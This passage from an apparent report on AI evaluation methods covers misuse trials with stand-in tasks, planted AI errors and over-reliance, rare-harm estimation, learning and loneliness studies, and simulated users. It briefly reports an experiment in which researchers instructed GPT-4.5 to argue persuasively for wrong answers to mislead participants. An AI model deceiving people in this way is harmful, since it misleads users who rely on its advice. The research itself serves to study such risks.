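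With misuse, the benefit and the harm come from different people doing different things, so measuring two outcomes on one task is not enough. Researchers can instead give some participants legitimate tasks and others harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, and vary whether participants have AI and whether its safeguards are on. The table shows invented success rates for such a study.

| Type of task | No AI | AI without safeguards | AI with safeguards |
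|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks | 40% | 70% | 66% |
| Stand-ins for harmful tasks | 10% | 30% | 14% |

Without safeguards, the AI adds 30 points to success on legitimate tasks and 20 points on the harmful stand-ins. With safeguards, it adds 26 and 4. The safeguards therefore keep 26 of the 30 points of benefit and remove 16 of the 20 points of risk.

A single score would hide this. Average success across both types of task falls from 50 to 40 percent when the safeguards are on, so they would appear as a 10-point loss on a pure measure of capability. If the score were instead a count of refused harmful requests, a model that refused everything would get top marks despite being useless.

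In this design, the safeguards' effect on legitimate tasks is harder to measure than their effect on the harmful stand-ins. If each person does one task, about 100 people per group are enough to detect the fall from 30 to 14 percent on the harmful stand-ins, but detecting the fall from 70 to 66 percent on legitimate tasks takes about 2,100 per group. With 100 per group, the estimated fall on legitimate tasks would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Legitimate tasks are safer and easier to arrange, though, so researchers can recruit more people for them or give each person several.

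Marcoccia's team used the same crossed structure for a different purpose. They varied whether participants had access to AI and whether they gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They predicted that the money would make people more willing to decline a question, but that AI would weaken this effect.

In the experiment with a reminder of the payments before every question, the share of questions declined rose from 32 to 41 percent without AI and from 2 to 8 percent with it. These increases were too similar to support the prediction, and two other experiments of similar size didn't support it either. The payments raised accuracy from 11 to 16 percent among people with AI, but did not raise it among people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues could tell that the gain was specific to people with AI only because they also tested payments on people without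 it.

Stand-in tasks are a particular problem when safeguards are on. The biology trials used harmless materials and ran with safeguards off. A filter for weapons questions might miss a question about a harmless virus, and researchers would then wrongly conclude that the filter does nothing. Developers can set the filter to treat the stand-in as dangerous, much as the ARIA applications had to treat television plots as secret, but the study would then test a modified filter instead of the one they release.

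The success rate could also return from 14 percent to 30 percent for anyone who got around the safeguards, so a study of ordinary participants needs a separate test in which experts try to break the safeguards.

### Planted errors

Mistakes by honest users are easier to study, because researchers can control when the AI is wrong. Suppose people get 70 percent of a set of questions right alone. They then use an AI that is right 90 percent of the time. When the AI is right, they score 95 percent, and when it is wrong, they score 30 percent:

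average with AI = 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 30 = 88.5

With the AI's help, people's average score rises by 18.5 points. On the questions the AI gets wrong, though, they score 40 points lower than they would alone, as long as those questions are no harder than the rest. Planting the errors at random ensures that the questions are equally hard.

If those two scores stayed the same, the AI would help on average whenever it was right more than about 62 percent of the time. Evaluators can therefore learn little about over-reliance from a high average. Suppose a new version is right 99 percent of the time and users stop checking it, so their score on the cases it gets wrong drops from 30 to 10 percent. Their average would still be above 94 percent, only 0.2 points lower than if they had kept checking.

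*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports experiments of this kind with 1,372 people. Participants were given seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. They could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation. Compared with people who had no AI, participants scored 25 points higher when the AI was accurate and 15 points lower when it was faulty. At those rates, even an assistant wrong 60 percent of the time would slightly raise the average score. Access to the AI also made people more confident, even after its errors.

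Many people fall for the tempting answer unaided, so the researchers needed the group without AI to distinguish participants who had followed the AI from those who had made the same mistake on their own.

Professionals follow bad advice too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers put errors into the advice on three cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the other half.

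The 73.3 percent is an average over three cases with sound advice and three with flawed advice. If the doctors did as well as the other group on the cases with sound advice, they scored about 62 percent on the rest. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice. The trial shows that errors in the advice lowered doctors' scores, but because every doctor could use AI, it doesn't show that they would have done better without any advice.

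Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

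Researchers can also use errors the AI makes on its own. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists the Oxford medical trial as an example. Natural errors are more realistic, but researchers can't control how many there are or where they fall. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used a compromise. They left the AI's answers unchanged but chose ten questions for each condition so that it was right on six and wrong on four. They reported how often people agreed with the AI when it was right and how often they found the correct answer themselves when it was wrong.

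| Task and what people saw | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, answer with explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles, answer with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law school admission questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law school admission questions, answer with explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

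On the visual puzzles, the two displays produced almost the same overall accuracy, but people recovered from more than twice as many AI errors when they saw probabilities. With 20 people per condition, that difference could be due to chance. On the law school questions, explanations from the language model improved both agreement and recovery, so they seem to have helped people reason as well as persuaded them. Even with explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

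Low recovery can reflect hard questions as well as over-reliance. People without AI solved only 24.6 percent of the visual puzzles, so most of those who failed to correct an error would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway. AI systems tend to fail on hard questions, so researchers who use natural errors need to know how people do alone on the same questions.

### What happens when users learn about the errors

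All these experiments make the AI wrong much more often than a good product would be. It was wrong 30 percent of the time for the radiologists, 40 percent for Cohen's participants and half the time for the doctors given flawed advice. Researchers can correct for this by reporting the scores for right and wrong advice separately and combining them at a realistic error rate, as in the formula above. The calculation assumes that people react to an error the same way however often errors occur.

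*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this assumption. Each participant, most of them psychology students, discussed five reasoning questions with an advisor. In most conditions the advisor was GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

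In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, the model persuaded 95 percent of those it had always advised correctly, 80 percent of those it had advised correctly half the time and 61 percent of those it had always misled. Participants had been especially unsure about that question, so about 40 percent could be expected to switch by chance. Across the experiments, when participants received no feedback, a consistently wrong model persuaded them 48 percent of the time and a consistently right one 38 percent.

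People who never find out which answers were wrong seem to treat a bad advisor much like a good one, which supports combining the scores at a realistic error rate. Someone who asks a chatbot about a mole or a pension, for example, may not find out for years whether the advice was right. But when people get prompt feedback, they adjust, so a high rate of planted errors could make them more suspicious than they would be of a real product.

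However, Jones and colleagues had told the model to be as persuasive as possible, an instruction that an ordinary chatbot making a mistake doesn't have. Their experiments therefore come closer to measuring the risk from a model that someone has set up to mislead people. Participants whose advisor was always wrong thought it about equally likely that the advisor had made honest errors and that someone had told it to deceive them.

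Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the trial in Pakistan, gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on three other language models' ratings of the advice's accuracy. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 percent interval: 1.4 to 13.9).

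The traffic light worked on errors that the researchers had inserted, which other models could probably recognize. Language models often learn from similar data, so they may share mistakes that nobody inserted, and the light could then be green when the advice is wrong. The trial's main score also combines cases with sound advice and cases with flawed advice. Separate scores would show whether the doctors rejected more bad advice or made better use of good advice.

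Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object to the whole approach for tools that support clinicians. They argue that measures such as trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to show when a tool is useful. For example, a doctor might respond to a doubtful suggestion by ordering another test rather than accepting or rejecting it, and an experiment that records only the final diagnosis would miss this. The objection is strongest for experts with other sources of information, since a member of the public who has only the chatbot's answer often does have to accept or reject it.

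### Rare, severe harm

Suppose a trial covers 600 cases and no one comes to serious harm. If the true rate of harm is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^600. The highest rate that would still give a clean result at least 5 percent of the time comes from

(1 − p)^600 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 0.005

The trial therefore can't rule out a rate of about 0.5 percent, or 5,000 serious harms in a million cases. When no event occurs in n cases, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases.

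Few trials come close to that size. The median study covered in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants, which gives a limit of 2.7 percent, and only three of the 16 studies had more than 1,000. The limit is also higher if the same people contribute several cases. If 60 people contribute ten cases each and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 600 cases carry about as much information as 316 independent ones, and the limit rises to nearly 1 percent.

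Showing that AI has increased a rare harm is even harder, because the harm also occurs without AI. A trial needs about 23,500 people per arm to detect a doubling from 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

Targeted testing looks for rare, severe harms in the situations where they are most likely. If one conversation in 500 involves a dangerous combination of medicines, and a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 10 percent of those, the overall rate is 1 in 5,000. A trial with 600 ordinary conversations would include only one or two such cases and would have an 11 percent chance of producing at least one dangerous reply. If evaluators instead wrote 200 questions about dangerous combinations, they would expect about 20 dangerous replies.

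The 10 percent rate from a targeted test isn't the rate of harm among users, because the evaluators chose the questions for their danger. To estimate that rate, they need to know how often the situation arises, which they might learn from records of real use, and how often people act on a dangerous reply, which takes a study with people:

rate of harm = frequency of the situation × rate of dangerous replies × share of people who act on them

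If half of users would follow the dangerous advice, the rate is 0.002 × 0.10 × 0.5, or 1 in 10,000 conversations. The human study can use role-played cases and planted errors, so no one has to take the medicine.

Errors in the three figures multiply, so if each could be too low by a factor of two, the true rate could be eight times the estimate. The estimate also leaves out any dangerous situation that the evaluators didn't think of. An ordinary trial can occasionally reveal one by accident, but most will appear only when many more people use the system, so developers also need to look for serious harm after release.

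## Effects that show only over time or once the AI is taken away

A trial that ends too soon can also miss a harm or overstate a benefit. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a program may finish faster and get a better mark, but be unable to write the next program alone. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may feel better each time, but see less of their friends after a month.

### Removal tests and repeated measurement

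The score from an assisted session combines what the person can do with what the AI can do. That may be enough for an employer who plans to keep paying for the tool. But a school wants to know what the student has learned, which the assisted score can't show. That score can even rise while learning falls, because a student who lets the AI do the reasoning gets less practice.

A removal test measures the two separately. Researchers randomly assign people to practice with or without AI, then test everyone without it. They can calculate one effect for each stage:

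effect on assisted work = practice score with AI − practice score without AI

effect on learning = unaided score after practice with AI − unaided score after practice without AI

Suppose students who practice with AI score 80 in practice and 55 on a later test without it, while a control group that practices without AI scores 60 on both. The AI raised practice scores by 20 points but reduced learning, as measured by the unaided test, by 5. An unaided test at the end of the session measures what people remember right after practice, while a test a week later measures what they have retained. An effect of zero doesn't mean that nobody learned anything, because the control group learns from practice too.

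Loneliness and emotional dependence have no equivalent of an unaided exam, so researchers measure them repeatedly over several weeks and compare the change in each arm:

effect = (after − before in the treatment arm) − (after − before in the control arm)

A control arm matters because people often join a study of loneliness when they feel especially lonely, and many would feel better a month later anyway. If loneliness falls from 50 to 46 points among chatbot users and from 50 to 43 in the control arm, the users feel less lonely than before but 3 points lonelier than they would have without the chatbot. Repeated measurements show whether an effect grows, or fades as the novelty wears off.

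### Consultants doing data science with ChatGPT

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, ran a removal test on 573 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in spring 2024. Most had no coding experience. The treatment group received ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and short training in using it. The control group received training in using public resources, including Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions.

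Each consultant attempted two of three 90-minute data science tasks: cleaning two datasets with Python, answering questions about statistics and machine learning, and building a model to predict soccer results. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would help but could not solve them alone. According to *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier draft of the paper, 44 BCG data scientists also did the tasks without AI as a benchmark. The table shows how many points below the data scientists each arm scored.

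| Task | Control arm | ChatGPT arm | Gain with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 below | 14 below | 49 |
| Statistics | 32 below | 12 below | 20 |
| Prediction | 43 below | 26 below | 17 |

Afterward, both arms answered five technical questions and were told not to use ChatGPT. One asked for the probability of getting three heads in three coin tosses, and another asked how to filter rows of data in Python. The ChatGPT arm did no better than the control arm, even on questions related to the tasks they had just done.

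The earlier draft concluded that people retained "little to no knowledge". The later one reports only that there is no evidence of better answers, a claim better supported by a five-question test. With 260 people in one arm and 227 in the other, the difference between the arms has a margin of error of about 9 points either way on a question that half of them get right. The test could have missed a small gain in knowledge, though probably not one as large as the 49 points on the coding task.

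The consultants also had little reason to learn. They had to hand in a result within 90 minutes, and they spent at most three hours on the tasks. Wiles and colleagues note that longer practice might have different effects. The questions came straight after the tasks, so the study can't show what people in either group would remember a week later.

The ChatGPT arm did differ from the control arm in one measurable way afterward. When asked how likely ChatGPT was to solve four problems that it couldn't solve, these consultants gave estimates 5 to 10 points higher than the control arm did. Using ChatGPT had made them worse at judging its limits, which could affect whether they check its work in the future.

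### A university tutor that few students opened

In fall 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a semester-long trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). The tutor used GPT-4o and answered questions using each course's own materials. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would add the tutor. Barshay reports that 15 of the 30 added it (*Same researcher, opposite results*, 2026).

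Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course and found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD, a measure of the spread of scores) lower with access to the tutor. A drop of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all the courses, the drop was 0.29 SD and was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The abstract of the October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the 0.37 SD figure.

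Students with access also participated 0.90 SD less in online course activities such as discussions, assignments and quizzes. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large among first-generation students as among others. Homework scores didn't rise, so the results don't fit the pattern in which students do better with AI and then worse without it. Final grades also aren't a pure measure of performance without AI, because they can include work that students did with it.

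Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, objects that only about 15 percent of students with access ever opened the tutor, and around 40 percent of those used it in just one session. Most of the use was in one or two science and technology courses.

We can see how serious this objection is by calculating the effect of use, which is the effect of assignment divided by the difference in use between the arms. If the tutor affected only the students who opened it, and 15 percent did so in the sections of the same course, their grades must have fallen by 0.37 / 0.15, or about 2.5 SD, enough to take an average student to the bottom 1 percent of the class. Their participation would have fallen by 6 SD. Neither drop is believable for a tool that many of them tried only once.

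So either the offer affected students who never used the tutor, or much of the difference comes from something else. Instructors who had the tutor might have taught differently or set fewer online activities. Chance differences between instructors could also matter, because students in a class share one instructor's teaching and grading standards. Each instructor had about 79 students. If grades had a correlation of 0.1 within each instructor's group, the required sample would grow by a factor of 1 + 78 × 0.1, or 8.8, and the 2,379 students would provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. Comparing sections of the same course removes some of the differences between courses but not those between instructors.

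Calling the tool a "tutor" is also a problem, because only two instructors ended the semester with it in tutoring mode, which guides students toward an answer. The default mode gave students the answer directly. About 74 percent of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, while 11 percent involved practice or test preparation. Liu and colleagues accept that their findings apply to the tool as the university set it up and not to more guided tutoring.

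The trial is good evidence that a university shouldn't expect higher grades just from adding a chatbot to its course pages, but weak evidence that using one lowers grades. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that students also had other AI tools, so the trial compared an extra chatbot with whatever students already used. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the paper, told Palmer that the study had no clear findings. The university has put the wider release on hold.

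### Guided tools and open access

One disputed trial is not enough to show whether AI helps students learn. A November 2026 review by Stanford University's AI Hub for Education found 52 papers with causal evidence on AI in education, up from 20 in March. Five of the new studies of students took place in American schools, up from none in the earlier review. The reviewers still warn against applying the findings broadly to American schools.

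The March review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), found that AI improved students' mathematics practice, programming and writing while they had it, but had mixed effects on later tests taken without it. Tools that offered step-by-step reasoning instead of direct answers looked more promising than general chatbots. Newer evidence is less favorable to specialized tools. *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know* (Meltzer, 2026) summarizes the November review as showing that most AI tools don't help students learn, and that those made for education aren't necessarily better than general chatbots.

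Individual experiments have found both losses and gains in learning after students use AI. The Maryland paper cites earlier trials in which general chatbots improved students' work while they had help but left them worse off without it, a "learning penalty" that safeguards in tutoring tools may reduce. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 6,000 middle-school students using a mathematics practice program. AI help brought marginal gains on a later test when students had to master one skill before moving to the next.

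Restricting access doesn't always help, though. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students to study a textbook alone, with an AI tutor available throughout, or with a tutor they could use only after reading by themselves. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 SD on average. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read first.

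An ordinary chatbot can also produce learning that lasts at least a week. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 0.27 SD higher on an unaided test right afterward, and the gain was still there a week later. The quality of their essays changed little.

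The students' reasons for using AI may explain why they learned and the consultants apparently did not. Fischer's students were preparing for an exam that they would be paid for doing well on, and Contractor and Reyes's students used AI more to explain difficult ideas than to draft text, while the consultants needed a finished product. This explanation fits the results, but none of these trials tested it by giving people the same task and varying whether they expected an exam without AI.

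A small study in Iran tried to change how students used AI. In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) divided 50 engineering students on a four-week statistics course into three groups. One practiced without AI, one used GPT-4o-mini freely, and one used the same model after training in how to learn with it. Among other rules, the third group had to ask for hints and reasoning before answers, and to check the model's output. Everyone took weekly quizzes without help, and a final exam two weeks after the last quiz.

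Trained students followed an average of 3.2 of the 6 rules, compared with 2.4 among those with free access. The guided group also tended to do better on the unaided quizzes, though not during practice. But the researchers balanced the groups by hand instead of assigning students at random, and for the analysis of scores they moved four students to a different group based on how they had used the model. Students who ask for hints may be more diligent anyway, so the comparison can't show that the guidance caused the better scores.

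Even a well-designed tutor can't help students who don't use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 Tennessee schools for two years in a trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy. Schools that received it gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, about what students gain from the same kind of practice without AI. Students seldom used the tutor, and Oreopoulos and Low conclude that low engagement is the main obstacle.

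Looking only at heavy users doesn't solve this problem. Barshay describes a study of Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor offered to 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. Those who solved more than 50 problems with it over the year scored 0.11 SD higher on a state-style year-end test than similar students who used it less. Nobody assigned students to heavy use, so the difference could reflect motivation or teachers' choices as well as the tutor.

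### Loneliness and emotional dependence

The difference between assigned use and chosen heavy use matters just as much for emotional effects. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week randomized study in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic). This made nine groups of about 109 people each. They measured loneliness, time spent socializing with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that is compulsive or gets in the way of daily life.

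Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the topics probably caused these differences. The lower dependence is surprising, since intimate conversations might seem the most likely to create dependence.

Across all the groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, and had more problematic use. The researchers set only a small daily minimum and participants chose how much more to use it, so this pattern doesn't show that heavy use causes loneliness. If a chatbot had no effect, but lonely people used it for 20 minutes a day and everyone else for five, heavy users would still be lonelier on average. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps, but it doesn't account for later events. A breakup in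 the second week, for example, may make someone lonelier and also lead them to use the chatbot more.

At first, the voice versions seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. The researchers assigned the voice, but participants decided how long to talk to it, so the heavy users in each group may have been different kinds of people.

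Every participant used ChatGPT, so the study can compare versions of a chatbot but can't show whether people would have been better off without one. It also provides little evidence about people who seek out an AI companion. Someone who uses ChatGPT for a few minutes a day because a study requires it may never become attached to it, and the average effect in such a group could hide serious harm to a few people.

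To find out whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to vary the amount of use. They could recruit people who already use a companion chatbot a lot and ask a randomly chosen half to use it less for a month. Not everyone would comply, but the researchers could still compare the two halves as assigned. They would need to watch for distress, because cutting back could make people lonelier for a while. Measuring again some weeks later would help separate that reaction from any lasting benefit of using the chatbot less.

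### What drop-out and changing models do to long studies

People leave long studies, often for reasons connected with the outcome. In a trial with 100 people in each arm, a chatbot might make 20 of its users much lonelier and not affect the other 80. If those 20 quit, the remaining users will look no lonelier than the control arm, and the trial will find no harm.

Even when drop-out is equal across a study's arms, different kinds of people may leave each one. Amanlou's study excluded 13 of its 50 students from the final analysis because they missed too much of the course. Each of the three groups lost four or five students, but with only 12 or 13 left in each, a few unusual departures could have changed the averages.

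Unequal drop-out also affected the consultant trial. Each arm started with 493 people, but 260 finished both tasks in the ChatGPT arm and 227 in the control arm. This difference could be due to chance, but ChatGPT may also have kept some people from giving up. If those people were weaker than average, including them in the analysis would understate ChatGPT's benefit.

Wiles and colleagues used Lee bounds to check whether uneven dropout could explain their results. This method calculates the effect under the most and least favorable assumptions about who stayed. The ChatGPT arm had 33 extra finishers, who can't be identified, so researchers compare it with the control arm twice, once without its 33 highest scores and once without its 33 lowest. For people who would have finished in either arm, the effect should lie between the two results, assuming that getting ChatGPT didn't make anyone quit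 who would otherwise have stayed. All the main gains remained significant.

Researchers can reduce the problem by paying people to complete the final measurement even if they have stopped using the chatbot. Someone who quits the chatbot in the second week can still fill in the loneliness questionnaire in the fourth.

When a model is updated during a trial, the effects of the update can be hard to separate from those of continued use. Suppose that users' dependence rises sharply in week three, just after the developer releases a warmer, chattier version. Researchers could identify the likely cause if participants had started on different dates, so that some were in their first week when the update arrived and others in their fourth. A jump on the same date for everyone would point to the update, while a jump in everyone's third week would point to the length of use.

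Freezing the model avoids this confusion, but the results then apply to an older product. The Maryland trial tested a tutor based on GPT-4o in fall 2025, and its results came out a year later, when newer models were available. In a two-year trial such as Khanmigo's, the product can change between the first and second years. Students in the control arm may also start using better chatbots at home, which would shrink the measured effect.

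## Simulated users and automated graders, checked against people

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so evaluators sometimes have one language model play the user and another grade the conversation. For the Oxford medical trial, Bean and colleagues spent nearly eight weeks collecting responses and paid each participant £2.25. They also ran 300 conversations between language models and simulated patients, also played by language models, which required no recruitment. Evaluators can rerun a test like this on every new model with the same simulated patients.

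The savings are worthwhile only if the simulated users behave like people and the grader judges as people would. Researchers have to check both against real people, which reduces the savings.

### How a simulated user works

A simulated user is a language model prompted with a goal, a persona, some private information, and rules for replying and stopping. In a test of RentGuide, an invented housing chatbot, the goal could be to find out what to do about an eviction notice. The persona might be a 58-year-old tenant who writes short messages and dislikes forms. The private information could include the date on the notice and the fact that the tenant has already paid the rent. The rules might require the model to send one message at a time, mention the payment only if RentGuide asks about it, and stop once it has a clear next step or has sent ten messages.

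A program then passes messages between the two models. At the end, the simulated tenant answers the same questions a human participant would.

The private information matters most, because if the simulated tenant pastes the whole notice and every relevant fact into the first message, the test is a benchmark again. Bean told the model simulating patients that it had no medical knowledge and should use everyday language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. Chang and colleagues used a simpler prompt for ChatBench. They gave the model an exam question and had it write an opening message to the chatbot. After each of the chatbot's replies, the model either submitted an answer or wrote another message.

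### Simulated users compared with real ones

Chang's team had thousands of conversations from the human study, so they could train their simulated user on real behavior. They turned each conversation into one training example for each user message and one for the answer the person finally chose. They trained GPT-4o on conversations about 237 questions, then had it hold ten conversations about each of the other 159. The table shows how well three methods' predictions correlated with real users' accuracy on individual questions.

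| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, free-text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Training raised the correlation by 22 points for GPT-4o and 26 for Llama. Before training, the simulated user predicted people's results less accurately than the benchmark did, mainly because it rarely made the mistakes people make and so greatly overestimated how well they would do. After training, it clearly beat the benchmark for GPT-4o but only slightly for Llama. Its estimates for individual questions were still off by an average of 15 to 17 points, though part of that error comes from the small number of real users per question.

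The training and test questions covered the same subjects, and the same pool of participants had discussed both sets with the same two chatbots. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the simulated user would predict results for a new chatbot, which is the main reason to want a simulated user.

Bean's simulated patients had no such training. GPT-4o played all of them and held ten conversations with each of the three medical chatbots about each scenario. The simulated patients chose the right health service in 57.3 percent of cases, while real participants using chatbots did so in fewer than 44.2 percent. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, compared with fewer than 34.5 percent for real participants.

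The simulated patients also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten chose the right service or none did. Running the same prompt ten times is therefore closer to interviewing one patient repeatedly than to interviewing ten patients.

Overestimating everyone's score would matter less if the simulated patients struggled with the same scenarios as real people. For each chatbot, Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating simulated patients' scores to real people's. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real people did too. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a service, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming a condition, so the simulated scores didn't help predict which conditions people would miss. Each line was fitted to only ten scenarios, but the margins of error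 for all six slopes exclude 1.

The likely reason is that GPT-4o can't ignore its medical knowledge just because a prompt tells it to. It had the whole case, which it could diagnose almost every time when tested alone, so it probably identified which symptoms to mention and which of the chatbot's suggestions to believe, both of which real participants found hard.

### Why simulated customers are too easy

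Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop, and a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people play the same customers in 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

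They scored how closely each simulated user matched people on a given behavior. If M is how often the simulated user does something and H is how often people do it, then

match = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

The score is 100 when the two rates are equal. The table gives some of the rates for people and for GPT-4o as the customer, and the resulting scores.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o | Match |
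|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

Other simulated users gave too much information. One included almost twice as many order numbers and similar details per message as people did. Real customers were also more likely to complain when something went wrong, whereas simulated customers would politely try another way.

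Zhou and colleagues averaged four such measures of behavior with two others: how closely the agent's success rate with simulated customers matched its rate with people, and how closely the simulated customers' ratings of the agent matched people's ratings. The best simulated user scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people, compared with each other, scored 92.7. Using a more capable model didn't reliably raise the score. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1.

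These differences make the agent look better than it is. It completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. The human figure is also imperfect, because the participants were role-playing.

An evaluator can't fix this by subtracting 14 points from every score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 points, so scores from tests with different simulated users aren't comparable. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a company that relied on them could miss the problems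 that affect those customers most.

Better instructions have had limited success in making simulated users more realistic. Zhou's team wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some behaviors became more human, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes a Google project in which the prompt told simulated shoppers to quit if they became too annoyed, but a gap in realism remained.

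*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in testing chat assistants if the prompt includes a detailed profile of the user. That is compatible with Zhou's results, since a simulated user can be too polite and still rank assistants in the right order. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the ranking.

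### ImpactBench and expert ratings of realism

Many evaluators have no human conversations to compare with their simulated ones, so they have experts judge whether the simulated ones look real. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) used this method. The benchmark, released in October 2026, tests ten models on 809 behaviors that may help or harm users, such as encouraging them to reason independently or claiming to understand them better than their families do. It contains 48,540 conversations, each with a simulated teenager or adult who sends up to six messages.

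To choose the model that would play the users, the researchers had six candidate models act out the same ten scenarios. Five experts from the project rated the realism of each conversation from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had produced it. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average rating. Ten internal experts later rated 86 conversations from the full system and judged 81 percent of them somewhat or very realistic.

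Those ratings show that the conversations are plausible, but not that real users would behave the same way. Some people write polite, well-organized messages, so an expert reading one has no reason to object to it. In Zhou's study, GPT-4o wrote politely too often, about half the time compared with 15 percent for people, and noticing this requires counting across many conversations from both. A panel can also pick the most realistic of six models when none is realistic enough.

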